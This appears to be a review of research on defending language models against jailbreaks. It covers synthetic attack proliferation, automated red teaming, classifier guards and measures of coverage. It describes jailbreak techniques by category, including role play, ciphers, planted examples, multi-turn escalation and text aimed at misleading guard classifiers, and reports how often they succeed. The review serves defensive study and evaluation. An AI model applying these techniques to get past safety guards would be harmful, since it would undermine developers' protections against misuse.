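# Synthesizing attack variants to broaden safeguards beyond observed jailbreaks

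## What a jailbreak fix covers and three ways to widen it

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Developers train models like ChatGPT and Claude to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons and so on, and users have looked for ways around that training since the first public chatbots appeared. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes jailbreaking as looking for a modified prompt P′ that draws an on-topic answer to a prompt P that the model refuses. The modification might be a role-play frame, an encoding, a gradual approach over many turns, or a combination of these.

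A developer that sees a jailbreak can block that exact prompt, but this helps very little because the next attacker will write a different one. The developer wants to increase coverage, which is the share of possible attacks, seen and unseen, that a safeguard stops. Observed attacks are usually few, so developers generate synthetic ones, typically with a language model, and train the safeguard on both.

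### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote in July 2026 that some jailbreaks unblock only minor bad behaviour while others open up a wide range of harmful outputs, and that the field has no agreed framework for describing this difference in severity. Universal jailbreaks are among the most severe. Each is a single reusable method that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Xander Davies compared a universal jailbreak to a recipe for repeatedly getting harmful and accurate information, as opposed to a model saying something toxic once.

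*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, explains why a single bad answer matters less. Sharma and colleagues worry about a non-expert trying to carry out a long technical process. Such a person cannot check the model's claims, so the answers have to be reliable. The process has many steps, so the model has to give specific, detailed help with nearly all of them. In their toy model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step in a sequence. With ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a method that worked 95% of the time, it would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Sharma and colleagues call the toy model illustrative, since it treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and an attacker who can retry a failed step or look it up elsewhere will succeed more often than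 the formula predicts.

Each study sets its own threshold for "most forbidden questions". Sharma and colleagues gave their attackers ten questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, used eight, and counted an attack as universal if it drew answers to all eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which tested several companies' models for the research organisation FAR.AI, required a success rate above 75% in at least one domain. A model with no universal jailbreak under one of these rules could easily have several under another.

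### Refusal training and classifier guards

A developer can build the safeguard into the model or put it next to the model. Refusal training builds it in by adjusting the model's weights so that the model declines harmful requests. Wei and colleagues traced the failures of refusal training to two causes. The first, competing objectives, arises because the model is also trained to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, and an attacker can write a prompt in which these goals conflict with refusing. The second, mismatched generalization, arises because safety training covers a much narrower range of skills than general training, so the model may be able to process a request in an odd format without having been trained to refuse it there.

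A classifier guard is a separate detector that can block a conversation. An input classifier reads the prompt, an output classifier reads the answer, and an exchange classifier reads both together. The guard doesn't have to be helpful, and a developer can retrain it without touching the main model. But Wei and colleagues warned that a filter less capable than the model it protects may not recognise a request that the model can decode.

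Sharma and colleagues compared refusal training and classifiers on a sample of prompts from people they had invited to attack a guarded model. They measured attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden content under a stated grading rule. The rate was about 16% for a helpful-only model, which its developer has trained to help but not to refuse. Refusal training lowered it only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding both input and output classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The 16% looks low for a model with no safeguards. Sharma and colleagues think the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the guarded model's defenses, which would mean many of the prompts could not obtain the forbidden content from any model. The relative drop is therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

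### Technique and content

Every attack combines a technique (how it gets past the safeguard) with some content (what it asks for). A fix for one attack can fail to generalize to other techniques or to other content.

An older study still offers some of the clearest evidence that a fix for one technique may not cover others. Wei and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and none of the role-play attacks they tried on it succeeded. A combination of other techniques still got answers to 84% of their 32 test requests, and at least one attack in their collection worked for each request. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on successful attacks and found that the improvement did not reliably generalize, for example from text to code. Narrow fixes are still common practice. In July 2026 Anthropic responded to a reported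 bypass of its Claude Fable 5 model with a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in that report. This is a sensible quick response, but a high blocking rate on the reported technique is no evidence of how well the classifier blocks other techniques.

Some safeguards cover only certain kinds of harmful content. *RSafe* (2025) describes a guard model, ShieldGemma-9B, that had learned four categories of harm (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material) and missed a harmful example outside them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found the same problem in deployed systems. Companies sometimes add a monitor for one category of request, such as biological misuse, and leave other categories much easier to reach. AISI also found uneven coverage within categories, with models answering some malicious requests without a jailbreak. When experts chose the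 combinations of techniques, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5, while the four other domains they tested stayed about as vulnerable or became more so. This is consistent with a safeguard built around one subject, although outside tests cannot show what xAI, Grok's developer, changed.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) reports a counterexample. In most cases, a detector called FrameShield did nearly as well on harmful goals absent from its calibration data as on familiar ones. The difference may lie in what a detector responds to. One that responds to the disguise should work whatever the harmful goal, but one that responds to subject matter needs calibration data on that subject.

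### Three sources of synthetic attacks

Jailbreak proliferation keeps an attack's technique and changes its content. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term. In that paper, a language model summarised the strategy of an observed attack and then wrote another in the same style for a different harmful request.

Automated red teaming mostly changes the technique. A model or program tests a system by searching for attacks that work against it, including kinds that nobody has yet reported. In practice, the line between this and proliferation is blurry. Sharma and colleagues gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known techniques and asked it for new attacks, and some attacks produced this way will closely resemble the known ones.

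The third source is a constitution, which here means a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A model generates examples for every entry, so this source needs no observed attack. The examples cover varied content but don't disguise it, so Sharma and colleagues also applied translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques to them, singly and in combination. The permitted entries matter too, because the model uses them to generate harmless examples similar to the forbidden ones.

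### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers know 20 techniques and a developer forbids 50 topics. A grid with techniques as rows and topics as columns has 1,000 cells, each a possible kind of attack. An observed jailbreak fills one cell. Proliferation applies that jailbreak's technique to all 50 topics, filling its row. Automated red teaming fills cells in other rows. Written rules ensure that the developer has not left out a column.

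Attackers also combine techniques. Twenty techniques make 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), so adding pairs alone expands the grid to 210 rows and 10,500 cells.

| Training examples in hand | Cells filled | Share of single-technique grid | Share of grid with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observed attack | 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| All 20 techniques, one topic | 20 | 2% | 0.2% |
| One technique, all 50 topics | 50 | 5% | 0.5% |
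| All 20 techniques, all 50 topics | 1,000 | 100% | 9.5% |

A filled cell means that the developer has training data there, not that the guard stops the attack. Guards generalize to some empty cells and fail in some filled ones, and the experiments have to measure how much they do of each. Still, the extra rows are a real problem. Wei and colleagues tried three simple techniques on Claude v1.3 that succeeded on 0%, 16% and 38% of requests when used alone, and on 66% when all three were combined. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) likewise hypothesizes that techniques a model resists one at a time can get through when combined. Twenty techniques is also a modest number. Timm and colleagues worked with 67 and counted over 10⁸ valid variants, even after restricting how the techniques could combine.

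They also state that their list is not exhaustive. This is a worse problem than size, because the coverage score leaves out any technique missing from the list. If a 21st technique exists, a guard that blocks all 1,000 cells scores 100% on the grid but may fail on every topic when an attacker uses that technique. *DoubtProbe* (2026) describes the space of jailbreaks as open-ended, fast-moving and hard to enumerate in advance. So no one can compute coverage of all possible jailbreaks, and any reported figure measures coverage of a particular list.

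Where the failures fall matters as much as how many there are. Suppose two guards each stop 950 of the 1,000 single-technique cells, or 95%. If the first guard's 50 failures are scattered over the grid, two or three to a row, an attacker gets an occasional harmful answer, whereas 50 failures in a single row of the second guard's grid give the attacker a universal jailbreak. Under the FAR.AI threshold of 75%, a row with 38 of its 50 cells open would be enough to count as one.

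### Three tests of coverage

The easiest test uses new examples of a known technique. The tester keeps some attacks, called held-out attacks, out of training and checks how many get through. Peng and colleagues used separate sets of harmful requests for training and testing so that a guard could not pass by memorising prompts.

Out-of-distribution variants, which are held-out attacks that differ from the training examples in kind and not only in wording, are harder. The tester decides how different to make them. For an attack that hides requests in a cipher, Peng and colleagues trained on two encodings and tested on a third. For another, which fills the prompt with planted examples of bad behaviour, the variant used more examples, which seems a much smaller change. Accuracy can drop sharply on unfamiliar material. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against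 Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 85.3% of a full test set but only 33.8% of novel prompts from outside the public datasets. According to the paper, the model may have overfitted to public benchmarks, or test items may have leaked into the training data.

The hardest test is an adaptive attacker, someone who changes the attack in response to the safeguard. Researchers use "adaptive" loosely. The "adaptive attack" of Wei and colleagues succeeds on a request if any of 28 prepared attacks works, and it doesn't include creating new ones. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that search against the live target. Real adaptation is open-ended, and the outcome depends on the attacker. Paid attackers in one programme tested a version of the guard that Cunningham and colleagues built, and found no jailbreak that answered every question in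 full detail. But experts outside that programme found universal jailbreaks for the same version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

### The price in wrongful refusals

Any attack success rate should be reported with the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguard wrongly blocks, because a guard that blocks every conversation stops every attack but is useless. The developer chooses the score at which a classifier blocks a request, and lowering that cutoff stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. *DoubtProbe* notes that training for broader coverage can also make a guard more cautious. To keep the comparison fair, Peng and colleagues set the cutoff of their retrained guard so that it refused as often as the original.

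Refusal rates on ordinary traffic vary widely. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues first exposed to attackers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any company to ship. Their improved method, with the same constitution, refused about 1.74%. The figure usually quoted from that paper, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, is for a classifier with a different constitution that covered only chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues later reported a refusal rate of 0.05%.

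Average refusal rates over all traffic also hide which users get blocked. Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless control request when it came inside a role-play attack, so the fix had apparently taught the model to reject the role-play format regardless of the request. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. AISI suggests that misuse categories with few benign applications may be easier to defend for this reason. Cybersecurity has many benign applications, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5's safeguards block some cyber tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous.

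## Generating variants of one observed jailbreak: the Rapid Response experiment

Peng and colleagues were pessimistic about permanent defenses. Attackers had publicly broken some of the strongest ones within hours of release, and a decade of work on a similar problem in computer vision had made little progress. So they accepted that some jailbreaks would get through and asked how well a developer could recover after seeing a handful of them.

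Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it but not while the model is writing it, because a thorough check may be too slow or need a human. For the same reason, all their defenses work on the prompt. Screening a prompt adds little delay, and the model can still show its answer word by word.

### Six strategies and their variants

The benchmark, RapidResponseBench, uses six attack strategies published by other researchers. For each strategy, Peng and colleagues generated one set of attacks for the defenses to learn from, one to test them on the same strategy, and one to test them on a variant of it. Each set used 100 harmful requests picked at random from AdvBench, a public collection, and no request appeared in more than one set.

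The attacks targeted GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama Guard 2, an input classifier from Meta, screened every prompt first, and a larger Llama 3 model judged whether the attack worked. Harmless queries came from WildChat, a public collection of messages people sent to ChatGPT.

| Strategy | What the unseen variant changed | Closest match in the training attacks |
|---|---|---|
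| An attacking model refines a prompt until it works | Added translated words, misspellings and stray characters | The nested-task attacks, which used the same disguises |
| Harmful request nested in an innocent-looking task | Used a different kind of task | Two other kinds of task |
| Persuading the model to warn instead of refuse | Added a further instruction that conflicts with refusing | The same attack without the addition |
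| Many planted examples of bad behaviour | Used more examples | The same attack with fewer examples |
| Gradual approach over many turns | Encoded the user's messages | Gradual attacks in plain text, and requests in other codes |
| Request written in a cipher | Used another code | Two other codes |

In its plain form, the attack with planted examples never got past Llama Guard 2, which could see all the harmful text in the prompt. To make the attack qualify, Peng and colleagues added wording aimed at the guard, which is a language model and tends to follow instructions. The attack then worked on the two open models but still never on GPT-4o, so they left out that combination.

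### How proliferation works

The generator is an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 70B in the main experiment. Given one observed attack and one new harmful request, it summarises the attack's strategy and then writes its own version. If the observed attack was a conversation, the generator writes a whole conversation. Peng and colleagues also wrote the opening of the generator's reply, because it might otherwise have refused.

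They repeated this 1,000 times for each strategy, spreading the attempts evenly over different harmful requests. They gave the generator only one example at a time, because they assumed that a developer could not tell which observed attacks used the same strategy. This limit is realistic, since the successful attacks a developer finds in logs are not sorted by strategy.

The generated variants were uneven in quality. The paper prints two failures: a cipher attack that garbled its request, and another attack that lost the harmful request and became a question about how to make a household warning device. One of the examples printed as a success is about a different harm from the one on its label. The researchers apparently did little or no filtering. The training sets held about 5,000 attacks for GPT-4o, where five strategies worked, and about 6,000 for the other two models, where all six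 did, so nearly every attempt must have been included.

An attack about the wrong harm is still useful for training, because the guard only has to learn that these prompts are attacks. A prompt that has become harmless is worse, since it teaches the guard to block something innocent. But if such prompts are a small minority, the harmless WildChat queries in the training data should outweigh them.

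### Five defenses compared

Peng and colleagues gave the observed attacks, the generated attacks and harmless queries to five defenses.

| Defense | How it uses the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Retrains Llama Guard 2 on the attacks and an equal number of harmless queries | Best on known strategies and on variants, with the smallest rise in refusals |
| Text patterns | A language model writes a matching rule for each attack, and any match blocks the prompt | Success on known strategies fell more than 15-fold, but the rules were much weaker on variants |
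| Embedding classifier | Turns each prompt into a list of numbers and fits a simple classifier to them | Also lost much of its effect on variants |
| Few-shot guard | Shows Llama Guard 2 the five stored attacks most similar to the new prompt | Lost less of its effect on variants |
| Defense prompt | Adds a reminder, written by a language model, to the user's message | Sometimes did better on variants than on known strategies, but gained little from more generated attacks |

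The text patterns are a good example of a narrow fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them, with up to five tries per attack, and the program threw out any pattern that also matched harmless queries. On the known strategies, the patterns did nearly as well as any other defense. But they match particular strings of characters, and an attacker can change the characters without changing the attack. If Peng and colleagues had tested only on known strategies, the patterns would have looked like an excellent defense that takes little compute.

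The guard also takes fairly little compute to fine-tune. The method adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the classifier unchanged, and one pass through the data was enough.

All five defenses refused more harmless queries than the original system, although Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. Their figures for the fine-tuned guard probably make it look better than it is, because they used harmless queries from WildChat both to train it and to measure its refusals. They acknowledge that Llama Guard 2 had most likely never seen that collection, so some of the improvement comes from becoming familiar with it. Few of the ordinary ChatGPT messages in WildChat look like jailbreaks, so a guard could also learn to block every cipher or role-play frame, including harmless ones, with little effect on the measured refusal rate. Claude v1.3 appeared to have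 learned something similar about role play.

### What the fine-tuned guard achieved

After one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut attack success by 99.6% on known strategies and by 93.6% on unseen variants, averaged over the three models. Of every 1,000 attacks that had worked before, about 4 would still work if they used a known strategy and about 64 if they used a variant, a 16-fold difference that is easy to miss when comparing the two percentages.

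Peng and colleagues also measured how much of this came from proliferation. For comparison, they trained the guard on only the single observed attacks, repeated until the data set was as large as the one with generated attacks. This control rules out the possibility that the guard improved simply by training for longer. The average attack success rate across the known strategies and their variants was 12% without proliferation and about 1.3% with the full 1,000 attempts per strategy, a ninefold difference. Proliferation helped the text patterns and the embedding classifier much less, reducing attack success rates by about half.

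If known strategies and variants began at similar success rates, the two headline reductions leave an average of 3.4% of the original success rate. About 1.3% of all attempts still succeeded, which gives a rough estimate of 38% for the original rate. Training on the bare examples would then have removed about two thirds of the successful attacks, and proliferation would have removed most of the rest.

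By the same estimate, a known strategy would succeed on about 0.15% of attempts after the fix and a variant on about 2.4%. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 7% for the known strategy and 71% for the variant. Real attempts aren't independent, and one success is much less than a universal jailbreak. Still, the fix looks considerably weaker against a patient attacker who modifies the attack than one would expect from the 93.6% figure.

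Generating more variants helped more reliably than using a stronger generator. Among generators with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, moving from the weakest to the strongest cut the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, but some larger models did worse than smaller ones. The other defenses barely benefited. Peng and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including how varied the generated attacks are and how hard it is to stop the generator from refusing. A developer with a fixed budget would probably do better to spend it on more variants from a decent model than on a stronger model.

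### How unseen were the unseen variants?

Peng and colleagues wrote the variants themselves, to imitate attackers who modify a jailbreak once a developer has blocked it. Some are quite close to the training data. The guard was trained on all six strategies at once, so its training data already included the misspellings and stray characters in one variant, as part of another strategy. Another variant encodes a gradual conversation, and the training data included gradual conversations and encoded text separately, though with different codes. Passing these tests still matters, since attackers do combine techniques. But the benchmark never trains the guard on five strategies and tests it on the sixth, so the 93.6% doesn't estimate how well the guard would do against a new kind of jailbreak.

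None of the test attacks adapted to the updated guard either. The main text and appendices describe fixed sets of attacks, and no step in which an attacker searches for ways past the retrained guard. The experiment could have included such a step using existing strategies, because two of the six already use an attacking model that adjusts to the target's replies, and that model could have run again after each update. Peng and colleagues write that attackers who know about the rapid response method may be able to design attacks that exploit its specific weaknesses, and they leave the question to later research. Cunningham and colleagues also warn from experience that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of cases.

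One later experiment did adapt attacks to a defense that stores known examples, and the defense still blocked nearly all of them. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that compares each prompt with a database of known jailbreaks, among other checks. The researchers had a language model reword 1,440 jailbreak prompts aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, an open model, until each no longer resembled anything in the database. The share of prompts that got past the input stage fell from 6.9% to 3.3%, and the share that produced a harmful answer fell from 4.9% to 1.4%, probably because the rewording also removed whatever had made the attacks effective.

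This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The rewording stopped as soon as the similarity score dropped low enough. The procedure did not search for prompts that also got past the other checks and still worked on the model, as a serious attacker would.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* offers a more optimistic view of why a fix might transfer. It hypothesises that new jailbreaks are not fundamentally new. If so, a guard that had learned the recurring elements would recognise many attacks it had never seen. The overlap between the variants and the training attacks in RapidResponseBench fits this hypothesis but cannot confirm it, because Peng and colleagues chose both.

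### A similar method in production

The three models in the experiment date from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates are a poor guide to current systems. The method remains more relevant. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used the closest later version since April 2026 to update the guard it sells to customers. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this version works.

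When a new jailbreak technique gets past the guard, Sangfor's security staff write a description of it and collect at least 30 examples. A language model turns the description and examples into rewriting rules that capture the form of the attack. The system applies these rules to plain harmful requests from ten categories and to harmless requests, which keep their harmless label. Each round produces about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless.

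The harmless half is the main improvement on Peng and colleagues, whose generator wrote only attacks. A guard given harmless requests in the new form can learn not to block a request for its form alone. The effect was large for role play, where the weakness of Sangfor's production guard was almost entirely overblocking. It already caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. After the update, it caught 98% of the harmful prompts and blocked under 2% of the harmless ones.

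Ming and colleagues also found that the choice of examples can matter as much as the number. Their system runs the current guard on every generated example, keeps all the examples that the guard misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, and discards many of the easy ones. For a new category of harmful requests about gambling, training on 2,740 selected examples gave slightly better results than training on all 4,000. Discarding all the easy examples made the results clearly worse. Peng and colleagues had found that more generated attacks were better, but they compared only quantities.

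Sangfor updated its guard one threat at a time, so the results show how the guard did on a technique just before the update for that technique, when it had learned only from other threats. RapidResponseBench lacks this comparison. The scores below are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 100 and fall both when the guard misses harmful prompts and when it blocks harmless ones.

| Technique | Original guard | Just before its own update | Just after | Published attack of the same class, before and after |
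|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 74.8 → 94.0 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 88.6 → 98.0 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 77.3 → 92.4 |

Five updates for other threats, including two other jailbreak techniques, raised the score on mathematical notation by about 11 points. The update for mathematical notation itself raised it by another 28. The updates also improved the guard's performance on the attacks in the last column, which Ming and colleagues reproduced from other researchers' work and never used for training. So the guard generalized well to other attacks of the same class, but only a little to other classes.

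The results come from the company that sells the guard, and attackers could not search for new attacks against the updated versions in these tests. The system also handles only single requests or single exchanges, so the results don't cover the gradual conversations that Peng and colleagues included. But the test prompts for the new threats came mostly from real customer traffic, which makes them more convincing than variants the researchers invented.

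Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without passing them to the security staff. A threat counted as handled if the new guard reached the company's own passing score. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that generate the examples are weak in such languages, and two rounds of training failed. This failure adds to the mixed results on generator quality in *Rapid Response*. A slightly better generator may make little difference in most cases, but proliferation is useless if the generator cannot write the attack at all, and an attacker may well choose a technique because the generator cannot write it.

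Yang, Chen and colleagues try to avoid retraining in *Retrieval-Augmented Defense* by keeping a database of known attacks, which their detector searches for each new prompt. This is much like the few-shot guard in the original comparison. Adding an attack to a database is faster than training a model. Ming and colleagues object that such defenses generalize weakly to variants of the stored attacks, although the rewording experiment in *GuardrailAgent* is some evidence against that.

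### When fast repair is enough

Peng and colleagues say that their method reduces misuse only under certain conditions. The developer has to notice new jailbreaks before malicious users exploit them, and then update the system quickly. The method also requires that no single failure be catastrophic. Finally, the update has to generalize to whatever attackers try next, which is the condition the benchmark measures.

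Noticing an attack is hard because a guard that misses one usually gives no sign of it. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, studied this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained a detector every week on its own past decisions, with no new human labels, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless queries. This worked as well as having humans label everything each week.

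The detector, which learned from its own labels, worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Part of the data set simulates jailbreaks spreading from a public website, with popular ones appearing more often, so the detector received many familiar attacks alongside the new ones. The attackers were also unaware of the detector. Piet and colleagues found that the approach fails against completely new attacks, as expected, because a detector that labels a new jailbreak harmless trains on that mistake.

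Piet and colleagues built a second method for detecting new attacks, which resembles proliferation but is used as a test. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request, attaches it to several other known harmful requests, and checks whether a model answers them. The method found some attacks that the first detector had missed. It still missed 4.1% of jailbreaks while flagging 1% of harmless queries, which would mean many false alarms on a busy service. Piet and colleagues think it may be better suited to helping human analysts than to automatic retraining.

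Another option is to look for unusual prompts, but this misses attacks that look ordinary. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) shows why a developer would want to detect new attacks. Llama Guard blocked 72% of plain harmful prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of them under three kinds of jailbreak. The paper proposes a system that retrains the guard when a prompt looks unlike the guard's training data. When Ming and colleagues tried the system on their six threats, it flagged between 20% and 60% of the examples for four of them and none for the other two, which were categories of misinformation written in ordinary prose. Sangfor still learns of most new jailbreak techniques from customers, its own testers, research papers and security forums.

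Once someone has confirmed a new threat, Sangfor's system takes 16 to 24 hours to retrain and test its guard, including about two hours of human work. The company's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. An attacker with a working universal jailbreak could ask ten questions in an hour, so the update mainly protects against people who would have used the jailbreak later. Whether it stops the first malicious user depends on who finds the jailbreak first. Peng and colleagues hope this will usually be someone harmless, and recommend bounties and responsible disclosure to make that more likely.

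Peng and colleagues write that rapid response alone may also be inadequate if one harmful output can directly cause serious damage. The method suits misuse that takes many exchanges over a long period, because the developer has time to notice and step in. It also helps if people tend to try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear, before they use it for anything dangerous.

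Anthropic uses rapid response as one of several defenses. Its ASL-3 protections, introduced in 2025 against misuse of its models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, aim to make jailbreaks harder, detect those that occur and improve the defenses over time. The company said it expected people to find new jailbreaks. Its safeguards report lists rapid response alongside real-time classifiers, monitoring after the fact, access controls, a bug bounty and threat intelligence. Several of these help Anthropic discover jailbreaks, and the classifiers have to block misuse until it does.

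Learning from attackers is also risky, because *Rapid Poison* found that an attacker can corrupt the data used to retrain the guard, making it block harmless prompts or let jailbreaks through. Partly for this reason, Sangfor's staff confirm the threat and check the examples before each round. Ming and colleagues accept the delay in order to keep bad data out.

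## Training on attacks found by automated red teaming

Proliferation starts from a jailbreak that somebody has already used, whereas automated red teaming lets a developer look for weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Usually, a language model proposes attacks, the target model answers them, and a judge, typically another model, scores the answers. The developer trains the target to refuse the attacks that worked, then repeats the search on the retrained target. Sharma and colleagues describe training on successful attacks, whether people or models found them, as common practice for models such as Claude and Llama 3.

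### The first large search

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, ran the first half of this loop at DeepMind. They used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to write questions meant to make a chatbot, also running on Gopher, give offensive replies. A smaller classifier, trained on human attempts to provoke chatbots, flagged the offensive replies. Gopher wrote half a million questions from a one-line instruction, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

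Reinforcement learning raised the rate of offensive replies above 40% by rewarding the question-writing model whenever the classifier rated a reply as offensive. But 78% of the resulting questions contained the same word, because the model had converged on variations of a single hypothetical question. A stronger penalty for departing from its original way of writing made the questions more varied but less effective. The simple questions are probably better training material despite their low success rate, since thousands of versions of one question cover only one weakness.

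The search also found failures that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies, 37 never appeared in a data set of conversations in which paid testers had tried to provoke chatbots. Perez and colleagues proposed retraining the chatbot on its failures, or training it together with the attacker, but tested neither.

### Filling a grid so that the search keeps moving

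*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), a project led from Meta, dealt with the repetition by having each search fill a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination.

At each step, the program picks a stored prompt at random and a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the stored prompt twice, first to fit the new cell's risk category and then to fit its attack style. A filter discards the result if its wording is too close to the original. Otherwise, the target answers the rewritten prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The cell then stores whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer.

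The judge compares answers instead of scoring them because models agree with people more often on comparisons, and because a fixed scale has a maximum, after which scores can't show further improvement. Moving prompts between cells also helps. The search found fewer working attacks when Samvelyan and colleagues wrote every prompt from scratch or allowed rewriting only within a cell.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked on the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% worked on two less robust models. The search needed the similarity filter as well as the grid to keep its prompts varied. Without the filter, success rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of overlapping wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused its most effective prompts across cells.

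### What the second search found

Samvelyan and colleagues ran 15 searches against Llama 2 7B to make training data. For training, they used 1,200 prompts from 12 of the searches, paired with refusals written by a larger Llama 2 model. They kept the 300 prompts from the other three searches for testing.

| Test of Llama 2 7B | Attack success before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
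| Held-out prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| A new search against the current model, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 39% |

In the first row, only one of the 300 held-out prompts (0.3%) succeeded, but these prompts came from the same procedure as the training prompts, and the search had tuned them to the old model. The new search could tune its prompts to the retrained model. It used the same ten risk categories and ten attack styles, and it found a working prompt for about 39 of the 100 combinations, even though the training data had included 12 examples of each.

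This is still a large improvement over the 92 cells the same search filled before. However, anyone who had seen only the held-out result would have expected an attacker to fail almost everywhere. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of searching and training to help more, but they did not run any.

*Rainbow Teaming* also tested the model on PAIR, a method in which an attacking model revises a prompt after each failure. PAIR's success rate fell from 14% to 0%, which the paper describes as improved safety against out-of-distribution attacks. That description seems generous, because PAIR also uses a language model to write fluent prompts, and the 14% baseline apparently comes from a version of PAIR that used the same model as *Rainbow Teaming* to write them.

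The side effects look small. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point, and a helpfulness score fell from 0.518 to 0.513. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the drop in helpfulness to training on attacks without any harmless examples. The helpfulness score is a weak substitute for measuring how often the model refuses harmless requests, particularly those that look like attacks.

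A developer also can't save money by searching against a weaker model. Prompts found against Mistral 7B worked on it 96% of the time, but on Llama 2 7B only 1% of the time. Prompts found against Llama 2 worked on Mistral 64% of the time. Nothing in a search against a weak model favors prompts stronger than that model requires, so the developer has to attack the model it wants to protect, and repeat the search after each round of training.

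### Trying to block one topic

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, took on what looked like an easier problem, stopping models from helping with bomb-making while leaving all other abilities intact. An answer counted as harmful only if it gave correct, specific details that went well beyond an encyclopedia's and would be enough to build a lethal device. The researchers judged the answers themselves because a system could use any automated judge as a filter and get a perfect score by construction.

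Ordinary safety training did well against known attacks. None of 321 published jailbreaks worked on the Claude 3 models, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, and PAIR succeeded on at most about 2% of attempts. But a question the researchers wrote by hand and adjusted for each model worked in 2 to 10 out of 10 tries. It was about an unusual type of device, which the models apparently did not treat as part of the forbidden topic.

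Wang and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse up to 3,725 attacks from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They mixed in harmless requests, including attacks reworded just enough to make them harmless. Three versions with different mixtures allowed 1.7%, 0.55% and 0.39% of HarmBench's test attacks through, and refused 2%, 2.7% and 4.3% of harmless requests. As usual, the versions that blocked more attacks also refused more harmless requests, though the refusal rates are approximate because they come from counting stock phrases of apology.

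They also tested five existing classifiers, including two versions of Llama Guard 2. They set each classifier's cutoff low enough to stop every successful attack, then measured the share of harmless requests it would refuse. They considered a classifier broken if that share was more than 5%.

| Attack | Success on GPT-3.5 Turbo before training | Success on the three trained versions | Harmless requests refused by the existing classifiers | Harmless requests refused by the new classifier |
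|---|---|---|---|---|
| 321 published jailbreaks | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| PAIR | 0.4% | 0% | 0–6.5% | 0.12% |
| Hand-written question | 100% | 10–60% | 0.24–96% | 0.12% |
| Text meant to mislead the classifier | Not applicable | Not applicable | 31–100% | 0.12% |
| Computer-optimised strings of characters | 100% | 0–97% | 23–100% | 0.12% |

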